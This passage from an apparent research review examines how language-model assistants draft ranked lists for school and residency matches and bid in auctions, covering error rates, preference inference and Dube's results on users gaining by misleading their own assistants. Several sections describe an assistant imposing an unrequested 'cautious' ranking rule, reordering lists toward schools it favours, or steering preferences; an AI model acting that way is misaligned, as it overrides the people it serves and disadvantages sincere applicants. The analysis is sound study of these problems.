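Zhu and colleagues also tried a version of DA in which students never submit a full list. Because the priorities they used met the condition for obvious strategyproofness, students could be questioned one at a time. A student who has top priority at some remaining school is asked whether that school is their favorite of those left. A student who says yes gets the seat at once. If the student says no, the procedure moves on, and they will get a school at least as good as the one they turned down as long as they keep answering truthfully. When one student has top priority at all the remaining schools, that student chooses among them.

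If each answer and each real choice counts as a decision, Claude made 16 errors in 194 decisions (8.2 percent) and Gemma made 3 in 210 (1.4 percent). Gemini made none in 179 and GPT-4o none in 188.

Claude's 8.2 percent error rate on the questions is not comparable to its 5.8 percent for full lists, so the difference does not show that the questions made it less truthful. A full list puts six pairs of schools in order, and its error rate is the share of those pairs ordered wrongly. A student who says yes to the first question has not put any pair in order and may never reveal how they would have ranked the rest. A false no can also fail to show up in the partial ranking that the answers reveal. When the researchers scored those partial rankings the same way as full lists, all four models had an error of zero, even though Claude and Gemma had answered some questions wrongly.

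Thirteen of Claude's errors were false noes, in which it turned down its student's favorite school. The prompt may have contributed by saying that a school would remain available after a no, even though another student could take it before the next question.

The same researchers found clearer evidence for step-by-step formats in auctions, where both versions produce a bid in dollars. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder. The models bid $2.67 too little on average when they submitted sealed bids. They bid about 50 cents too little when the price rose in steps and each model only had to say whether it would stay in.

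Obvious strategyproofness may not be why people make fewer errors in step-by-step formats. Zhang reviews an experiment in which people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising price determine the result. This format is not obviously strategyproof, but it removed about half of the difference in errors between sealed bids and a live auction where bidders could see their rivals drop out. Letting people bid step by step removed only a further 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. A match could therefore keep its ordinary list and borrow from step-by-step formats, for instance by asking applicants to confirm each neighboring pair on their list.

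### Explanations, and what stronger models get wrong

The auction results suggest that an assistant's explanation is an unreliable way to judge its choice. Zhu and colleagues collected 21,990 short plans that models wrote before bidding. Telling the models that their bid decides whether they win, but not what they pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans written after that advice repeated the point. Asking models to think about the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2 to 43 percent, but did not measurably improve the bids. The researchers have not scored the explanations that models gave for their school lists.

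Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only in auctions. Under the standard rules, these models' bids differed from the true value by an average of 3 cents, so better explanations could hardly improve them. Many of the models' plans contained a formal argument that bidding the true value was best.

Two of the models made large errors when given a different description of the same auction. The new description stated that the highest rival bid sets a "price to win" and left out the phrase "second-highest". Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfectly truthful bids to an average error of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12 cents to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. In 145 of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 treated the auction as one in which winners pay their own bid, and correctly derived the best strategy for that auction.

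The new description was accurate and resembled the short account of the menu that helped people understand DA in the experiment by Gonczarowski and colleagues. The description that is clearest to a family may therefore not be the safest for a model, which might rely on familiar wording to recognize the rule. Nobody has shown that this happens in matching. But school districts describe DA in many different ways, and an assistant that confuses it with immediate acceptance could give bad advice confidently and with good arguments.

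### Working out who gets what

Under DA without a cap, an assistant can submit the best list without being able to run the match. It needs to calculate for other tasks, such as choosing a list under immediate acceptance or explaining why an applicant was rejected. Several benchmarks have tested whether models can reason through a matching problem.

*Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (Hosseini, Khanna and Singh, 2025) tested whether seven models could produce stable assignments from complete preferences. The reasoning models did well with 10 people on each side and much worse with 50. With 50 and random preferences, only Gemini 2.5 Pro produced any stable assignments, in 8 percent of cases. Giving the models the steps of DA did not help, because they already had the procedure but made errors keeping track of its steps while carrying it out. They were no better at repairing an unstable assignment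 than at producing a stable one from scratch.

The models in *EconEvals* (2025) had to assign workers to tasks without seeing the preferences. After each attempt, they were told about some pairs who would rather be together. Their notes include many sensible plans to reconstruct the preferences from these reports and then run Gale and Shapley's procedure.

A newer benchmark concerns questions that have no answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model, OSS-120B. Accuracy still fell quickly as markets grew. Letting the models write and run code helped, but they mostly used it to try out possible assignments, which works only in small markets. A short program that carries out DA would avoid this problem, so an assistant that needs to simulate a match should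 run a tested program instead of reasoning through the rounds in text.

The failures with incomplete preferences are more relevant to an assistant. If an applicant says only that X is better than Y and that X is better than Z, the order of Y and Z is unknown. In such cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give an answer anyway or to treat the input as faulty. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often made the opposite mistake, declaring two options incomparable when a chain of stated preferences connected them. Adding "not enough information" as a possible answer helped Gemini but led Claude to choose it when the answer was known.

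When asked to compare two sets of items from a ranking, all four models almost always chose the set containing the single best item, even if that was its only item and the other set had 20. They rarely identified this as an assumption. This tendency could affect couples, because two partners' separate rankings do not determine whether they would rather have a first and a tenth choice or two third choices. An assistant drafting a couple's list would have to ask them, but these models tended to assume an answer to such questions.

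### Conditions that neither experiment tried

The true ranking is the best DA list in a market of any size, so a model that copies it should do as well in New York as in a market of five, except that longer lists give it more chances to make mistakes. If 95 percent of five-program lists are correct and each neighboring pair is equally likely to be in the wrong order, about 87 percent of twelve-program lists would be correct. A computer can easily catch these errors by checking the submitted list against a ranking that the applicant has approved. The results on gaming immediate acceptance are much less likely to carry over to a large market, where an assistant cannot see the thousands of other lists.

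Priorities were certain in both experiments. Hoshino and colleagues regard complete information as the hardest test of honesty because it makes profitable misreports easiest to find. But under DA no misreport is profitable, and a model with complete information may be able to verify this, while an assistant that knows only that an applicant's chance is "low" cannot. People misreport most when they expect to be rejected, and an experiment that gave models vague or discouraging estimates of an applicant's chances would show whether they do the same.

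The models also had an unusually clear task, because each received a complete ranking of programs with meaningless names and an instruction to get the best possible result according to that ranking. In practice, applicants may instead give an assistant a few contradictory remarks about schools whose reputations appear in its training data. The model also played the applicant in both experiments. An assistant advising someone else might defer to a user who insists on a misguided strategy, or might reorder the list to favor a school it rates as better for them.

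The strongest models of late 2026 would probably submit the true ranking almost every time in markets like these, given how well GPT-5 did in the auctions and GPT-5.2 did without extended reasoning. Repeating the same tests with them would therefore show little. Tests with a cap on the list, a couple's linked rankings or an unfamiliar description of the rule would show more, because a model could remember that honesty is best under deferred acceptance and still submit the wrong list.

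## Can an assistant work out what an applicant wants?

If an assistant misunderstands an applicant and drafts the wrong list, deferred acceptance (DA) finds the best place according to that list. Applicants rarely have a complete ranking, so an assistant has to infer it from what they write, what they choose and how they answer questions.

### What a wrong order costs

Under DA with no cap, swapping two neighboring entries matters only if both programs are on the applicant's menu of attainable places and nothing listed above them is. If an assistant swaps an applicant's two favorites, X and Y, there is nothing above them, and the average loss is

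P × [v(X) − v(Y)],

where P is the chance that both programs are attainable and v is a program's value to the applicant.

Suppose Ana values X at 10 points and Y at 7. In the earlier example, Ana could certainly get into either school, so she loses 3 points by listing Y first. If she had a 50 percent chance at X and an independent 80 percent chance at Y, both would be open 40 percent of the time, and she would lose 1.2 points on average. If the two chances were linked, both schools could be open from 30 to 50 percent of the time, for an average loss of 0.9 to 1.5 points.

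For two adjacent choices further down the list, P is the chance that the applicant can get into both but into nothing ranked above them. The same error can therefore have no effect on one applicant and do serious harm to another. Ana is sure to get X, so the order of Y and Z doesn't affect Ana's place, but it decides where Ben goes because he can't get X.

An assistant can use this formula to choose its questions. If it is unsure about several pairs of programs, it should ask first about the pair where a mistake is likely, both programs may be open and the difference in value is large. Forecasts of admission chances are useful for deciding which parts of a DA list to check with the applicant, but they are a bad reason to reorder the list.

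### Inferring a ranking from a paragraph

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested whether a language model could infer people's preferences from a short description. They recruited 781 people on Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. Each participant wrote advice for a friend who would choose tasks for them, including anything to avoid. Participants then ranked 50 realistic tasks, which paid $10 to $20 an hour and took 5 to 45 minutes, and could earn a bonus if their description fit their ranking. Finally, each chose one task to apply for, knowing that if several people chose the same task, a lottery would decide which one of them got it.

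The descriptions included information that would be hard to infer from a ranking. One person did most tasks on a phone, another refused to use a webcam, and a third avoided anything about animals after an upsetting experience. An assistant can apply such statements to tasks the person has never seen, just as it could apply a family's limit on travel time to hundreds of schools.

The rankings themselves were only partly sorted. The 50 tasks started in random order, and fully sorting such a list takes at least about 39 moves on average. The submitted lists were only about 19 moves from their starting order. Participants mostly moved their favorites into the top ten and left much of the middle where it was. Rusak and colleagues found the same pattern, though less severe, among teams of MBA students ranking 31 companies for a semester-long project. Those students had days to decide, and a DA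 match used their lists to assign the projects.

Leaving the middle unsorted may have been reasonable. When the researchers simulated serial dictatorship with randomly chosen groups of 50 participants, about 90 percent got one of the top 15 tasks on their lists, so mistakes further down would rarely have mattered. Some participants may also have been indifferent between the tasks they left unsorted. In a more crowded match, however, more applicants would get places from the unsorted part of their lists.

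The researchers had the model turn each description into numbers by considering a series of gambles. They gave the participant's favorite task a value of 1 and the task that the model judged to be the worst fit a value of 0. The value of every other task was the model's estimate of the probability p at which the participant would be equally happy to do that task for certain or to take a gamble that gave them their favorite task with probability p and the worst fit otherwise.

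The rankings implied by these values agreed with people's own lists far more than random lists would, although the researchers saw clear room for improvement. Excluding the favorite task left 1,176 pairs, and a random list would put about half of them in the wrong order. Agreement was closer for people who made more moves while sorting (a correlation of 0.38). Rusak and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the disagreement came from unfinished lists rather than the model. But people who sorted carefully may also have written better descriptions, which would produce the same correlation.

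The researchers also told the model each participant's favorite task, which they took from the participant's own list. The experiment therefore does not show how often a model could identify someone's first choice from a description alone.

### The Hylland-Zeckhauser rule

DA uses only the order in which an applicant ranks programs. Rusak and colleagues asked for numerical values to test a rule that also uses how strongly people prefer one program to another. *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proposed this rule, which works like a market with artificial money.

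*Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Liu, Tao and Yan, 2026) describes how the Hylland–Zeckhauser rule works. Every applicant gets the same budget, and each place has a price. Applicants spend their budgets on chances at different places, and each applicant's chances must add up to 100 percent. A 50 percent chance of a place costs half its price. The rule sets prices so that each applicant gets the best combination of chances they can afford and the chances sold for each place add up to 100 percent. A lottery then assigns the places with those chances.

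In the earlier lottery example, Nora and Omar value Pine, Fir and Yew at 4, 1 and 0 points, while Pia values them at 3, 2 and 0. If each of them has a budget of 1, the market clears at prices of 2 for Pine, 1 for Fir and 0 for Yew.

| Student | What the student buys | Average value | Average value under DA with a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Half a chance of Pine, half of Yew | 2 | 5/3 |
| Omar | Half a chance of Pine, half of Yew | 2 | 5/3 |
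| Pia | Fir for certain | 2 | 5/3 |

The three students submit identical lists under DA, so DA can't take into account that Pia minds Fir less than the others do. A rule that uses their values can give her Fir and improve everyone's chances, but it also allows an assistant to make a new kind of mistake. If Pia's assistant reported her values as 4, 1 and 0, the order would be right, but the rule would have three identical applicants and could give each of them an equal chance of every school. All three would then be back to 5/3 points.

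No applicant envies another's chances under this rule, because everyone has the same budget and could have bought the same chances. The result is also Pareto efficient before the lottery is run, provided applicants choose the cheapest of their equally good options. However, the rule is not strategyproof. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) describes it as approximately incentive compatible in large markets, meaning that one applicant among many has little to gain from reporting false values.

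Finding the right prices is also difficult. Liu and colleagues proved that computing them exactly is as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium in a three-player game. They also give a faster way to approximate the prices. On a scale from 0 to 1, it leaves each applicant at most about 0.076 below the best result their budget could buy. Other researchers have extended the rule to allow for priorities, which a school district would need.

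### Crowded and uncrowded markets

Rusak and colleagues used their participants' answers to simulate markets in which 50 people competed for the 50 tasks. They placed each person in two markets: a crowded one with the 49 people whose lists were most similar, and an uncrowded one with the 49 whose lists were most different. In each market, they assigned tasks in three ways:

- Serial dictatorship in random order, using people's own lists.
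- The Hylland-Zeckhauser rule, using the model's values.
- A single application, using the one task each person had chosen to apply for.

Two days after the first session, 704 of the participants came back. Each saw the tasks that the three methods had assigned them in one of their two markets and chose the one they liked best, without knowing which method had assigned which. Comparing two or three tasks is much easier than ranking 50, so these choices should be a better guide to what people wanted than their lists.

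In uncrowded markets, about 45 percent of participants chose the task from the single application and about 35 percent chose the one from serial dictatorship, which leaves roughly 20 percent for the Hylland-Zeckhauser rule. In crowded markets, the single application's share fell to about 30 percent and the Hylland-Zeckhauser share rose substantially. Serial dictatorship with people's own lists was the most popular method there, although according to the paper's abstract, participants preferred the model's matches to simpler alternatives when competition was high.

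The comparison also changes two things at once, because serial dictatorship used people's own lists and the Hylland-Zeckhauser rule used the model's values. A good rule could have made up for poor values, or good values for a poor rule. A more useful test for a DA match, which the experiment did not include, would run the same rule on people's own lists and on lists that a model had inferred.

In the simulations of crowded markets, the Hylland-Zeckhauser rule did better than the other methods when the researchers measured the results with the model's values. This comparison is circular because the rule had used the same values to assign the tasks. Rusak and colleagues raise this objection and answer that the model agreed strongly with people about their top-ranked tasks, and that the follow-up choices provide an independent check.

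The agreement about top tasks is weak evidence, since the researchers had told the model each person's favorite. They also report that the rule coped better with crowding when they judged the results by people's own lists, which is harder to explain by the model having been told the favorites. The follow-up choices are better evidence still, and suggest that the model's values contained information about what people wanted. They do not suggest that the values were more accurate than the lists.

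### Course allocation

Business schools have already asked students to report how strongly they want particular courses. In *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (2016), Budish and Kessler tested a new system for assigning courses at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Like the Hylland-Zeckhauser rule, the system gives students artificial budgets and looks for prices, but its budgets are nearly equal and each student gets a whole schedule of courses. In the experiment, 132 MBA students had ten minutes to assign values to individual courses and adjust the values of pairs that went especially well or badly together. They then chose between complete schedules.

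The values predicted 84 percent of these choices, and 92 percent of those where the student strongly preferred one schedule, so mistakes were more common where they mattered less. Students had more trouble reporting how much they valued courses than how they ranked them. Predictions that depended on how much a student valued the courses, and not just on their order, were 21 percentage points more likely to be wrong.

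These mistakes reduced the benefit of the new system. Based on the values students reported, 79 should have preferred their schedule under the new system and 35 their schedule under Wharton's old auction. When students chose directly between the two schedules, 56 consistently preferred the new one and 42 the old one. Wharton adopted the system in 2013 and taught students how to report the strength of their preferences.

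Some mistakes occurred because students could not enter certain preferences on the form, such as wanting at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday. They could easily have written this in a sentence, which is one reason to use a language model.

Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, simulated students who enter values for courses, with realistic mistakes, and write a paragraph about what they want. A language model reads the paragraph and judges which schedule the student would prefer in each of about 300 pairs. A second, smaller system uses these judgments to correct the values the student entered.

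Students got schedules worth 19.3 percent more to them on average than the ones they would have got from their original values, and 74 percent of students did better. When students answered 20 questions themselves in the same simulation, the gain was 14.2 percent. The language models answered 72 to 75 percent of the questions correctly. When the main model did not first work through the courses in each schedule step by step, its accuracy fell to about 60 percent and most of the gain disappeared. A stronger model, o1, got more than 80 percent right in a small trial.

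A model that is wrong a quarter of the time can still help because errors in different directions partly cancel out over 300 answers. Soumalias and colleagues tested this with artificial answers that were wrong at random. The gain was 26.5 percent when 70 percent of the answers were correct and 4 percent when 60 percent were, but at 55 percent students ended up worse off. Real models gained less than would be expected if their errors were random, perhaps because a model that misreads a paragraph keeps making the same mistake, which more questions would not correct.

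The simulation favored the models in two ways. A language model wrote the students' paragraphs from a complete set of values, so the simulated students knew exactly what they wanted and described it in detail. Seats were unlimited, so nobody had to fall back on a less preferred schedule. The gain also depended on how many mistakes students made. When the researchers halved the settings that controlled those mistakes, the gain fell to about 4 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

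### Describing preferences or showing them

An assistant could also learn from an applicant's choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared choices with written descriptions in an experiment with 267 people. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs with different prizes and odds, then wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose between similar lotteries for them. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions and another the 13 choices. Each copy then predicted the participant's choices in 13 new pairs.

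| What the model received | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65 percent |
| The participant's written instructions | 71 percent |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68 percent |
| All 13 choices | 74 percent |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73 percent |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to detect common departures from standard economic theory. Nearly everyone prefers the same lottery in an easy pair, so the choice reveals little about the person making it. An assistant would learn more by asking a family to choose between two schools that are hard to compare than between a famous school and one the family already dislikes.

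*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) distinguishes between people who cannot fully express what they want and AI agents that misinterpret what people have expressed. The lottery experiment points mainly to the first problem. Claude's descriptions worked about as well as the choices did, so text could hold the necessary information, but participants left it out. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's descriptions. An assistant could therefore ask the applicant to make a few choices, write down what it thinks they show and let the applicant correct it.

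Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants and written instructions for 28 percent, with the rest tied. Among participants for whom the method made a difference, 56 percent asked the researchers to use the better one, which was not significantly more than chance. When given choices and instructions that pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Two assistants with the same information about a family could therefore draft different lists.

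Schools differ in dozens of ways, whereas lotteries differ only in their prizes and odds. Shahidi and colleagues expect preferences to be harder to communicate when people care about more features, which may make choices more useful than descriptions. But an assistant would also need more choices to learn about all those features. Descriptions did even worse in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rank AI responses. Adding people's descriptions of themselves, or of what they wanted from AI, changed prediction accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the study measured only how similar the text was to the responses, and a model that reasoned about the descriptions might have predicted more accurately.

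For a school or residency list, the two methods seem best suited to different stages. An applicant's description of a travel limit or a required subject can rule out most of New York's 700 programs. Direct comparisons can then rank the few that remain. Both methods depend on honest answers, and some applicants may exaggerate to their own assistant.

### When tastes are still forming

The loss formula assumes that applicants know how much each program is worth to them, but many don't. A student choosing from hundreds of schools has not visited most of them, and a medical student may change their mind after every interview.

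Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to help people discover their preferences, as a coach or therapist might. In their example, an assistant notices that a home buyer keeps favoring houses that have large windows and are near parks, and suggests that the buyer cares about natural light and green space. But advice can also change what people want. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxation when AI agents act for people, cites research on how recommendation systems and AI advice can affect preferences.

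Suppose Ben values Y at 6 points and Z at 5. He has praised small schools, so his assistant points out that Z is small. He now values Z at 6 and Y at 5, so he ranks Z first and gets it. The advice left him a point worse off by his old values but a point better off by his new ones. DA worked correctly either way, because the list matched his preferences when he submitted it.

Whether the advice helped Ben depends on why he changed his mind. If he hadn't known that Z was small, he learned something relevant, and his new values are probably the better guide. The change would be harder to defend if he moved Z up only because the assistant mentioned it first or described it more warmly. Researchers could test for order effects by giving similar families the same facts in different orders. If the order affected their lists, the assistant would be influencing them for reasons unrelated to the schools.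 An assistant biased toward certain schools could do this systematically, but even a neutral one could influence lists this way, because it has to mention some school first.

The 50-task experiment gives some reason to expect such effects. Participants left many tasks close to where a random order had put them, even though they could move any of them. A family that receives a complete draft from an assistant may also leave much of it alone, especially if the draft looks carefully reasoned. The family's approval would then be weak evidence that the assistant had understood them. A company that trained its assistant on approved lists could teach it to repeat its own suggestions.

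As a precaution, applicants could name and order their favorites before they see a draft ranking. People seem to sort the top of a list most carefully, and a mistake there often does the most harm. The assistant could then suggest programs they had missed and ask where each one belongs. Residency applicants could also compare each program with the previous ones soon after the interview. If their answers change over the winter, the assistant could show them the earlier answers before they certify the list and ask what changed.

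## Is it safe to be honest with one's own assistant?

An applicant describes their tastes to the assistant, which then submits a ranked list to the match. Strategyproofness guarantees that no list gets the applicant a better match than their true ranking, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will submit that ranking when the applicant describes their tastes honestly.

Designers of such systems have mostly assumed that users will answer honestly. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) built language-model proxies that question bidders before an auction. Their best design needed a fifth as many questions as older methods to reach roughly efficient results, but they did not study whether a bidder could gain by misleading the proxy. Participants in the experiment by Rusak and colleagues could earn a bonus for descriptions that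 fit their own rankings, so the experiment does not show what people would write to get a better place.

### Within-range regret

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) works out when an honest description is the best one to give the assistant. Dube treats the assistant as a fixed map, so the same description always leads to the same list. The assistant's reachable set consists of every list it would submit in response to some description.

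Let t be the applicant's true tastes, d any description of them, and A(d) the list that the assistant submits in response to d. Write U(m) for the average value of submitting list m, judged by t, when everyone else is honest with their own assistants. Within-range regret is the gap between the best reachable list and the list that honesty produces:

W = (highest U(m) over all reachable lists m) − U(A(t)).

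The most that the applicant can gain by misdescribing their tastes is

G = (highest U(A(d)) over all descriptions d) − U(A(t)).

Dube's theorem is that G = W. In the proof, the possible descriptions produce every reachable list and no others, so the maximums in the two formulas are equal, and both formulas subtract the same honest result. An honest description is therefore best exactly when W is zero, that is, when the assistant is loyal to an applicant with those tastes.

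An assistant can have zero within-range regret and still be useless. If it submits the programs in alphabetical order whatever the applicant says, lying to it gains nothing because the list never changes. Dube therefore also measures ordinary regret, which compares the result of honesty with that of the best possible list, even if nothing the applicant says would get the assistant to submit that list. In 60,000 randomly generated games, within-range regret averaged 1.17 and ordinary regret averaged 1.64.

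### Assistants that copy

Some assistants copy the ranking they receive. Under deferred acceptance (DA) without a cap, the applicant then gains nothing by lying, because an honest description produces the true ranking and no other list can get them a better match.

Under immediate acceptance, the same assistant gives Ben a reason to lie. If he honestly reports X, Y, Z, the assistant copies that order and he ends up at Z, but if he says Y is his favorite, he gets Y. His within-range regret is the difference in value between Y and Z. An assistant that accounted for the rule and could forecast the other lists would put Y first for Ben if he described his preferences honestly, so he would have no reason to mislead it.

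Auctions show the same pattern. Suppose an assistant bids whatever its client says an item is worth. The client values the item at $200, and the only rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $300. In a second-price auction, honesty is best. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, an honest client never makes a profit, because winning costs the full $200. A client who reports $100 wins a third of the time and makes $100 on each win, for an average of about $33 per auction. If the assistant instead chose the best bid itself, honesty would be safe in the first-price auction too.

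### A cautious assistant

An assistant can also give applicants a reason to lie under DA. Suppose a company does not want families to focus on small differences between schools, so its assistant puts X above Y only if the applicant reports X as worth at least 5 points more. Apart from this rule, it ranks schools by the reported values.

Ana values X at 10 points and Y at 7, and could get into either school. If she is honest, the assistant puts Y first and she gets Y. If she says that Y is worth only 5, the assistant puts X first and she gets X, a gain of 3 points by her true values. No other list could get her a better school than X, so her within-range regret is also 3.

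Ana lied to the assistant so that it would submit her true ranking to the match. Other applicants have no reason to lie. Someone who values X at 10 and Y at 4 gets the right order by being honest, and so does anyone who prefers Y. Ben gets Y whether or not he lies, because X would reject him. If admission is uncertain, the average gain from lying equals the average loss when an assistant puts the two schools in the wrong order by mistake.

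The company's rule also affects other families. Suppose the other two students' true rankings reach the match. Ben gets X if Ana is honest, but if she exaggerates, she takes X and Ben gets Y. If everyone exaggerated just enough to get their true ranking submitted, DA would assign the same places as without the company's rule. Cities adopted DA partly to stop sophisticated families from gaining at the expense of sincere ones. A cautious assistant could bring that advantage back for families who know how to talk to the software.

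Dube proves a general version of this result for cases where each participant has one reachable choice that is best whatever the others do. If a constraint leaves those choices reachable, participants can still arrive at the same outcome by changing their descriptions. They may not be able to when the best choice depends on what others do, as it does under immediate acceptance. In Dube's example, two players each get 3 points for a safe choice. A bold choice gives a player 4 points if the other player also makes it and nothing otherwise. A constraint that removes the bold choice prevents the players from both getting 4, even though it seems harmless when tested against an opponent equally likely to make either choice, because the safe choice is better against that opponent.

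### The conflict between constraints and honesty

The cautious rule is one example of a constraint on an assistant. Dube considers three properties that a constraint might have:

- It is binding if an honest description no longer produces the best list that the assistant could have submitted without the constraint.
- It is truthful if an honest description is still the applicant's best choice.
- It is capability-preserving if some description still produces that best list.

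Dube proves that when there is a single best list, no constraint can be truthful, capability-preserving and binding. Suppose a constraint is truthful and capability-preserving. It adds no new lists, so the old best list is still the best one available. Because honesty is optimal, honest applicants must get a list of equal value, and only the old best list has that value. They therefore get the same list as before, so the constraint is not binding.

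In a match, several lists are often equally good. For example, any list with X first gets Ana into X. Dube also has a version of the result that avoids this problem by dividing an honest applicant's loss into the part a better description could recover, called within-range regret, and the part no description could recover. Under the cautious rule, Ana could recover all 3 points. If the assistant always put Y above X, she would still lose 3 points, but she would have no reason to lie.

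Whether an applicant can safely be honest also depends on when the assistant applies the constraint. In the earlier example, where lists are capped at two entries, Cal needs to use one entry on Z. If the assistant writes Cal's full list (Y, X, Z) and then keeps only the first two entries, Cal gets no place and would have done better to pretend that Z was the second choice. If the assistant instead chooses the best list of two, it will include Z, so Cal can safely be honest with it.

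Dube proves that honesty is always optimal with an assistant that picks the applicant's best option from those it is allowed to submit. Under a cap, picking the best option requires good forecasts of admission chances as well as good intentions. If the assistant wrongly thinks that X will take Cal and submits the list Y, X, Cal still has a reason to mislead it.

### Testing for within-range regret

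A company could measure within-range regret by giving its assistant many descriptions of the same applicant and comparing the results. Dube proves that calculating the regret exactly is computationally intractable in the worst case, so a tester must rely on samples. If the tester searches well, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. If the search misses the most profitable lie, the estimate will be too low.

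An update to the assistant can also make an old estimate wrong. Dube derives a limit on how much the possible gain can grow when assistants change by a given amount, so a company can wait to retest until enough changes have accumulated. This limit seems too loose to help in a large match, because it grows with the number of participants and swapping two entries on a list can cost an applicant a place. Retesting after every update would be safer.

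In July 2026, Dube tried the sampling method on 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. The models bid for a client in the first-price auction described above, where the best bid is half the item's value to the client. Dube shrank the bids without telling the models, counting only 40 percent of any amount above $40. For each model, Dube tried 25 reported values from $50 to $650 and compared the client's average profit from each.

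If a client who values the item at $200 reports that value honestly, a capable model bids $100, which shrinks to $64 and earns the client $29.00 on average. If the client instead claims a value of $375, the model bids $188, which shrinks to about $99 and earns $33.30, about $4.30 more than the honest report.

Dube found a positive average gain from lying with all 25 models, and also tested other arrangements.

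| Arrangement | Models tested | Average gain from misreporting the value |
|---|---|---|
| The bid shrinks after the model chooses it | 25 | $2.24 to $5.79 |
| The model picks from four allowed bids, including the best one | 5 | Zero for four models, $9.39 for GPT-4o |
| The model knows the shrinking formula and bids freely | 5 | $0 and $0.09 for two models, $8.98 to $14.10 for three |
| Every bid above $40 becomes $40 | 25 | Zero, but clients lose $16.20 on average |

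Dube tested five models in a second-price auction, where honest bidding is normally best. Shrinking the bids also made lying profitable for clients of all five models.

These figures are weaker evidence about real assistants than the number of models suggests. Seventeen models had the same average gain, $5.79, because they all bid half the reported value, up to a limit of $300. Anyone who knows that bidding rule and the shrinking formula can calculate the gain without testing the models. The test shows that many models can find the best bid in a simple auction, but the reason to lie came from a constraint that Dube added. Dube acknowledges this and leaves measuring models' existing constraints to future work.

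GPT-4o's result with the four allowed bids is more informative because nothing altered its choice afterward. It usually bid three quarters of the reported value instead of half, so a client could gain by understating the value by a third. A model's own mistakes can therefore leave an honest client worse off.

Dube did not test a match. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested under deferred acceptance (DA) put some schools in the wrong order, but it is unclear whether an applicant could have gained from misleading them. Exaggerating would not help if the errors were unrelated to how the applicant described the schools. But if a model mostly confused schools that the applicant valued similarly, the applicant could get a better list by overstating the differences. Researchers could check this by giving a model the same ranking with larger gaps between the values.

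### How far the theorem applies

The theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions. If an assistant is a fixed map, choosing a description amounts to choosing a reachable list, and W is defined as the gain from choosing the best one. Dube accepts that the result "generalizes and renames" earlier work on auctions. The result is still useful because a tester can check whether honesty is safe by examining the assistant, without having to catch applicants lying.

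The result also depends on what applicants can tell the assistant. In Dube's model, they can describe only their tastes, but Ana could tell a chatbot to put X first. If the chatbot always followed such instructions, she could get any list she wanted without lying about her tastes. Applicants in the residency match must also enter and certify their own lists, so they can correct a bad draft. Applicants therefore have the most reason to exaggerate when an assistant submits the list itself and does not take direct instructions about the order.

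A fixed map also leaves out assistants that react to each other. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies bidding agents that learn over many auctions which bids would have earned the most. Suppose two bidders value an item at 0.4 and 0.5 in a repeated second-price auction. If both are honest with their agents, the first bidder always loses. If the first bidder claims a value of 1, their agent almost always wins, at an average price of about 0.27. The rival's agent loses whatever it bids, so it never learns to bid the full 0.5, and its low bids keep the price down.

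When bidders use agents that learn from one another, they have a reason to lie to them in second-price auctions, even though bidding one's true value directly is always best there, but they can safely be honest with them in first-price auctions. The reverse is true of an assistant that simply bids the value its client reports. A strategyproof rule therefore does not guarantee that people can be honest with assistants that learn.

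Everyone can end up worse off when users mislead their own agents. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan give an example of two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. Each firm earns 1/36 if both report their costs honestly. A firm that understates its costs while the other is honest can earn 1/32, because its agent produces more and the other firm's agent cuts back. If both firms understate their costs, each earns only 1/50 in equilibrium.

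Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, find a similar problem with software that buys online advertising. In one of their examples with two advertisers, one wins three slots instead of two by reporting half its real budget, because the false report changes the bids that both advertisers' software settles on.

These auction results do not fit the theorem well, although Dube presents them as cases of it. The theorem holds everyone else's messages fixed, but in these examples lying helps a user because it changes what the rivals' software does. The equation could still hold if U(m) included those reactions, but then an assistant could submit the best list against its rivals' current lists and still leave its user with a reason to lie.

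The fixed-map assumption is more reasonable for a match than for online advertising, because a match runs once on sealed lists. Under DA, an assistant that submits its applicant's true ranking also doesn't need to react to others. Reactions would matter more under immediate acceptance if assistants kept revising their lists before the deadline based on forecasts of one another's choices.

### Whether applicants could find the right lie

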